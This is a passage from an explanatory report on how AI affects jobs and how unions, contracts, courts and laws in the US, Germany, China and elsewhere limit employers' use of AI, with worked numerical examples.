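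*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* gives a much larger number, estimating that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published the report in November 2026. It attributes the missing jobs mostly to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

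The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the gap of 1.5 million depends on a forecast. White-collar employment is about 31.9 million, compared with the 33.4 million it would have reached on its earlier trend. A slowdown in growth of 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019, unrelated to AI, would account for the whole gap. Slower growth in the number of available workers could have caused such a slowdown. The report says that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

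Job advertisements suggest a smaller change for entry-level workers. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the wider economy. These figures can also change quickly. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in advertisements between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 40% in July and 29% in September. AI systems did not become less capable over the summer, so something besides their capability must also affect the gap.

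### Denmark and Britain

Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. This makes it harder to blame AI for the American decline just because the same ages and occupations are affected.

British evidence points the other way. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI jobs panic is still waiting on the evidence* describes a study in which companies that used AI hired fewer junior staff and reduced entry-level pay, yet their average pay rose. Both can happen because average pay rises when a firm has fewer low-paid staff. If a firm has five juniors on £25,000 and five seniors on £55,000, the average is £40,000. With only three juniors it is £43,750, although nobody has had a rise. Someone looking only at average pay might wrongly conclude that AI had benefited the staff.

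### Call centres and offshoring

Customer service is one of the occupations in which young Americans' employment has fallen most clearly, and firms have sent this work abroad for decades. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), Revelio Labs reported that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

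The Philippines, a major destination for such work, seems to be an exception. Its industry association told The Straits Times that contact centres and related firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy, and its figure includes other outsourced office work, such as bookkeeping. But both reports could be accurate.

Suppose an American company closes a call centre with 100 staff and opens one in Manila with 80 staff and a chatbot. Employment falls by 100 in America and rises by 80 in the Philippines, so it falls by 20 worldwide. Someone might blame AI for all 100 lost jobs if they looked only at American data, or for none if they looked only at Philippine data. A worldwide decline is therefore better evidence of automation than a decline in one country, although weaker demand for customer service could also cause it.

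### Jobs from building data centres

AI also creates work for the people who build its data centres. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, Lichtenberg reports. This is more than the 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that Goldman counts as attributed to AI, and would offset more than two years of losses at the 11,000 jobs a month that Goldman estimated in June. Like the estimate of missing white-collar jobs, this one depends on an assumed trend, and some of these builders would otherwise have worked on houses or offices.

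The new jobs rarely go to the people who lose out. A graduate who cannot find a junior accounting post is unlikely to become an electrician in another state. Many construction jobs also end when the building is finished.

The construction boom could make AI seem to displace more young office workers than it does. Construction has little exposure to AI, so extra building jobs raise employment in the less exposed occupations that the Canaries study uses for comparison. If data centres had added two of the ten percentage points of employment growth in those occupations, the shortfall without them would have been about 18% rather than 19%.

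### Telling the explanations apart

AI, interest rates, past over-hiring and offshoring can all reduce the number of young people in office jobs, but they should leave different traces.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI | Hiring falls most at firms and in tasks where AI use grows fastest, even within one occupation |
| Interest rates | Hiring recovers after borrowing becomes cheaper, whether or not a firm uses AI |
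| Past over-hiring | The firms that expanded most in 2021 and 2022 cut hiring most, then return to normal |
| Offshoring | The same employers fill similar jobs abroad |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues took a step towards the first test by comparing states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and by much less in the states where they use it least. But states with many technology companies are likely to have both heavy AI use and a bigger hiring boom to recover from, so the effects of the two can't be separated by this comparison.

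A better test would follow individual firms and record what AI they bought, how much they had expanded before, how much they borrowed and whom they employed abroad. The ADP researchers cannot currently do this because ADP removes firms' identities from the data.

Even such a test might not cleanly separate the effects of interest rates and AI. Suppose high interest rates lead a firm to freeze junior hiring, and AI lets the remaining staff cover the work. If the firm does not resume junior hiring when rates fall, AI will have prolonged a freeze that interest rates caused.

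## How workers, unions and laws change deployment

Workers and lawmakers have begun to limit how employers use AI, even though economists don't yet agree on how many jobs it has displaced. Some limits ban a use, while others delay it or reduce what the employer gains from it. Contracts and laws set out what employers may do, but hardly anyone has measured what employers would have done without them.

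### AI investment after a firm unionises

*Labor Unions and AI Investment*, a study of US public companies by Park, Lee and colleagues, provides one of the few measurements of how unionisation relates to AI investment. Firms that unionised invested in AI more cautiously afterwards, especially if their employees felt insecure and AI was likely to disrupt their operations. But the link between AI investment and firm value was stronger at unionised firms, particularly those with good labour relations.

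Park and colleagues used a long-difference design, which compares the change over several years at firms that unionised with the change at firms that did not. This removes the effect of permanent differences between the firms, but not the effect of whatever led workers to unionise. If workers unionised because their firm was in trouble, for example, that trouble could also have held back its AI spending.

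An earlier version, *The New Industrial Revolution*, compared firms where unions narrowly won elections with firms where they narrowly lost. A firm where the union won 51% of the vote is probably much like one where it won 49%, so this comparison comes close to a random experiment. Unionisation reduced AI investment over the following five years. Since AI investment raised firm value, the researchers concluded that unions indirectly lowered that value.

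The two conclusions about firm value are compatible. Suppose a firm without a union invests $10 million in AI and gains $20 million in value, while a similar unionised firm invests $7 million. At the same rate of return, the unionised firm gains $14 million. It would need a return about 43% higher to gain $20 million. A stronger link between AI and value at unionised firms therefore does not show that unions raise firm value overall.

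The researchers' interpretation has also changed. A middle version, *From Resistance to Collaboration*, used the long-difference design too, but described unions' constraint on AI investment as resistance. The latest version describes it as additional scrutiny. Either would reduce investment most where workers fear for their jobs, so that pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. Conflict with workers does not always discourage investment, since the firms that Li and colleagues studied invested more in AI after press reports of labour problems.

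### Hollywood scripts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won limits on AI in the agreement that ended its 2023 strike. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft to rewrite, but it must disclose that AI produced the draft and pay the writer as if the draft did not exist (clauses reproduced in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI*, 2023).

Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for an original screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Under the rule, a writer hired to revise an AI draft receives at least $100,000 and credit as the first author. Without the rule, the studio could pay that writer $60,000 less. The studio can pay the lower rate only when it hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version.

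The agreement also stops studios from requiring writers to write with programs such as ChatGPT, and writers need the studio's consent to use them. A studio can still require software that does not write, such as a plagiarism detector.

These rules block one way for studios to save money with AI, but they do not protect the number of writing jobs. If writers choose to use AI and finish sooner, a studio may need fewer of them. The AI clauses also do not expressly forbid a studio from filming a script that no person wrote. However, US copyright does not protect purely machine-made work, which gives studios a separate reason to avoid such scripts. Their continued use of human writers is therefore weak evidence that the contract is working.

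The 2026 agreement, which runs until May 2030, keeps these rules and adds one about training AI. According to the WGA's memorandum (2026), a studio must notify the guild if another company pays the studio for a licence to train a commercial, public AI system on writers' scripts. The guild can ask for a meeting about the licence and payment for writers, but it cannot veto the licence. The rule does not cover studios that train their own models on the scripts.

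The actors' union has an agreement that requires studios to get an actor's consent before creating or using a digital replica of them, according to Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*.

### One operator per crane

Dockworkers have gone further and banned some machines through USMX's *Master Contract*. This agreement between port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association covers US ports from Maine to Texas until 30 September 2030.

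| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| New semi-automated cranes in the container yard | Allowed, with at least one operator per crane when serving ships and trucks at the same time |
| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement or arbitration |
| Minor changes that do not affect jobs or hours | Can skip the full procedure if both sides agree |

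S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract already banned full automation, so the union's three-day strike in October 2024 preserved the ban.

The staffing rule for yard cranes probably changes employers' calculations more. *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, published by Labor Notes, describes a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where workers lift and place containers by video link, which lets the employer assign several cranes to each person. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes. If one person could have operated three of them, the new rule would raise the minimum from 12 operators to 36 when the port was serving ships and trucks at the same time. The cranes may still be worth buying because they can stack containers more densely or help each operator work faster. The contract therefore makes using the cranes to help operators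 more attractive than using them to replace operators.

For other technology, the contract mostly causes delay. The employer must notify the union before buying it, and the two sides have 120 days to negotiate locally. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee also fails, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearing to decide. A disputed system can take seven months plus the length of the hearing, but the union cannot block it indefinitely.

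If an audit finds an employer in violation, the employer pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. That is roughly the basic annual pay of 32 full-time dockworkers at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so a large violation could still save money. The union can also stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

The contract also gives employers more reason to automate once it expires, because it raises the top basic wage by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour. If the bans lapse in 2030, employers may find it worth buying machines that were not worth the price in 2024.

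Industry experts quoted in California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement* blame union resistance for inefficient ports. But the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The ban may therefore prevent employers from saving on wages but do little to slow service for their customers.

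### Review before purchase at Deutsche Telekom

In Germany, employees elect works councils, which negotiate with management over matters such as schedules and performance monitoring. A 2021 law extended their right to be consulted on new technology to cover AI, and requires companies to pay for an expert to advise the councils. The councils also have a say in the rules for using AI to select people to hire, transfer or dismiss.

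Equitable Growth reports that management at the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom must consult the works council before buying new technology. Together they assess the risks to workers, then decide whether to prohibit the system or negotiate how to use it. Consulting the council first also protects the company from buying an expensive system that the council later opposes.

The agreements changed how the company uses several systems. Supervisors have limited access to data on individual performance and must use it to help employees improve, not to discipline them. These rules restrict software that analyses recorded customer calls. Call centre staff can choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up information for them. Most use it and have helped to correct its mistakes.

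Managers reported that service had improved and that fewer customers had to call back. This is encouraging, but other improvements at the company could have had the same effect, and the case study did not compare it with a similar company that had no works council. One of the two people who wrote the case study also works for an American telecoms union.

Job security may still explain why the staff helped. Employees who expect an AI assistant to take over their jobs have little reason to improve the assistant, while those whose jobs are safe benefit from a better tool. But that security came partly from a 2010 agreement that required the company to use automation to reduce subcontracting first, so contractors' staff would lose work before its own employees did.

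The city of Austin, Texas, has adopted a simpler version of prior review for its own staff. According to Hoodline's *Austin City Hall Puts AI on a Short Leash* (2026), the city must notify affected employees and consult unions before using AI in a way that would eliminate or significantly change jobs.

### Layoff notices that mention AI

US lawmakers have mostly asked employers to report displacement rather than prevent it. Many of the new rules add a question about AI to the notices that employers must already file before large layoffs, as Giella (2026) explains in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*.

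| Measure | Status | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | In use since March 2025 | Whether automation contributed, and which technology |
| Connecticut AI law | In force since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are related to AI or other new technology |
| California SB 951 | Signed on 30 September 2026 | Whether AI or other automated technology caused the cuts |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by both houses in June 2026 | AI's effect on hiring and business practices, every year |
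| US AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Proposed in both houses of Congress | Layoffs related to AI |

New York has the longest record, and it is not promising. According to the National Law Review, more than 160 companies filed notices in about the first year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. Over roughly the same period, employers nationwide publicly blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts.

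AI may have had little to do with the New York layoffs. But a company may also want to tell investors that AI is saving labour while seeing no benefit in telling the state. The form asks whether automation "contributed" to a layoff, which is open to interpretation when a company has several reasons for it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that the checkbox would mean little without clear guidance.

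These layoff notices do little to change the cost of replacing workers. The law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) that California's new law does not change the 60-day notice period, the size of layoff that requires notice or the penalties. Notices are also not required when firms stop hiring, which is where most studies have found AI's effect.

A New York bill would require annual AI reports that cover hiring. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill was still awaiting the governor's signature in late August, when the New York State Senate published its sponsors' appeal for her to sign it. Even if she signs it, firms could only guess how many people they would have hired without AI.

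### Chinese rulings on dismissal

Chinese arbitrators and courts have made some dismissals more expensive. In a case Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company dismissed a long-serving employee after switching from collecting map data by hand to using AI. Chinese law allows dismissal with ordinary severance when a major change in circumstances makes an employment contract impossible to carry out. The arbitrators found that adopting AI did not qualify, because it was the company's own business decision.

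A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in a case publicised in 2026. A technology company had an employee whose work AI could do. It offered the employee another post, with monthly pay cut from 25,000 yuan to 15,000, then dismissed the employee for refusing it. The court found the dismissal unlawful.

Ordinary severance in China is one month's pay for each year of service, and compensation for unlawful dismissal is twice that. An employee who earns 20,000 yuan a month and has worked for ten years would receive 200,000 yuan in severance, or 400,000 yuan if the dismissal was unlawful. If replacing that employee with AI saves 16,000 yuan a month, the company recovers the severance in 12.5 months and the higher compensation in 25. An unlawfully dismissed employee can ask for the job back instead of compensation.

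Companies can still use AI under these rulings. They can retrain workers, move them to reasonable alternative jobs, negotiate their departure or leave posts empty when people resign. Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier cases as strictly as American courts do, so the rulings are better evidence of what judges and officials consider fair than of how every dispute will end.

### Taxes on workers and machines

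Taxes can encourage automation even when lawmakers don't intend them to. US employers pay payroll taxes of 7.65% on most wages, so paying a worker $100 for a task costs the firm $107.65. An AI system that does the task for $104 saves the firm $3.65, but without the tax it would cost $4 more than the worker.

The wider tax system has a similar bias. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated that labour faced an effective tax rate above 25%, compared with about 5% for equipment and software after a 2017 tax reform. A 2025 law permanently let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, which makes it cheaper to equip the data centres that AI runs on. The law does not directly favour AI subscriptions over workers, because firms already deduct both subscription fees and wages immediately.

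Taxes designed to discourage automation are rare. In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax break for investment in automation equipment. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, although it only made a subsidy smaller. The Korea Times (2026) reports that the country still has the world's highest density of industrial robots. This is weak evidence on whether such taxes slow automation, since the change was small and South Korea might have had even more robots without it.

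The European Parliament rejected a call for a robot tax in 2017, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one for the United States in October 2025. The Layoff Trap proposes a tax on automated tasks, but these would be hard to measure. A tax on all AI use would be simpler, but it would also penalise an accountant who uses AI to find mistakes. Cutting payroll taxes would reduce the tax system's bias towards automation without requiring anyone to define automation, but the government would have to replace the revenue.

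### Who benefits from the limits

Rules that make dismissal expensive protect people who already have jobs, but may make firms less likely to hire graduates. Suppose a Chinese company thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will take over a new post within three years. If dismissing the employee would then cost six months' pay, the expected cost is 1.8 months' pay, or 5% of three years' wages. That may lead a company already unsure about hiring a beginner to use AI from the start.

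Requiring a person to stay involved does not guarantee that anyone checks the AI. In Boston, a proposed ordinance would require a human safety operator in every driverless car. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that opposes the plan, reports that the ordinance's sponsors and supporters want to protect drivers' jobs. An operator who almost never needs to act will find it hard to stay alert, as in the contracting paradox, and the rule would remove most of the saving that makes the cars worth running. If driverless cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Waymo's published data indicate, delaying them would also lead to more deaths.

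*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reports that more than three dozen US newsroom union contracts mentioned AI by May 2025, and that the stronger ones required journalists to oversee AI-assisted work. This oversight protects readers as well as jobs if journalists have enough time to do it properly. Workers can also scrutinise AI deployment without such a clause, as the union did when Commonwealth Bank cut jobs too early.

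Limits on AI can also shift its use elsewhere. OPB's *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (2026) found that none of the 12 US cities with robotaxis had the power to regulate them, because their states had reserved that power. This is consistent with companies avoiding strict local rules, though they may also have chosen those cities for their weather or number of customers. Some cargo can be sent through West Coast ports, where a separate union's agreement allows fully autonomous cranes. An employer barred from automating an office job can often send it abroad.

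When unions resisted Atlas, a humanoid robot, and other AI-powered technology, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, compared them to the Luddites and said, "you cannot dodge a great cart that is rolling toward you." Delaying automation can be valuable even if unions do not prevent it. In Levy Yeyati's model, slower adoption let more displaced workers retrain before they gave up. Delay helps less if nobody pays for the retraining, or if the employer waits for the contract to expire without testing the system in the meantime.

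Most workers have no collective agreement that could delay AI deployment. Only about 6% of US private-sector employees belong to a union. Even in Europe's service sectors, where unions are stronger, a survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* found that only 20% of unions had a collective agreement on AI, while 42% were discussing or negotiating over it. These agreements usually don't cover freelancers and first-time applicants, who seem to be among the first to lose work to AI.
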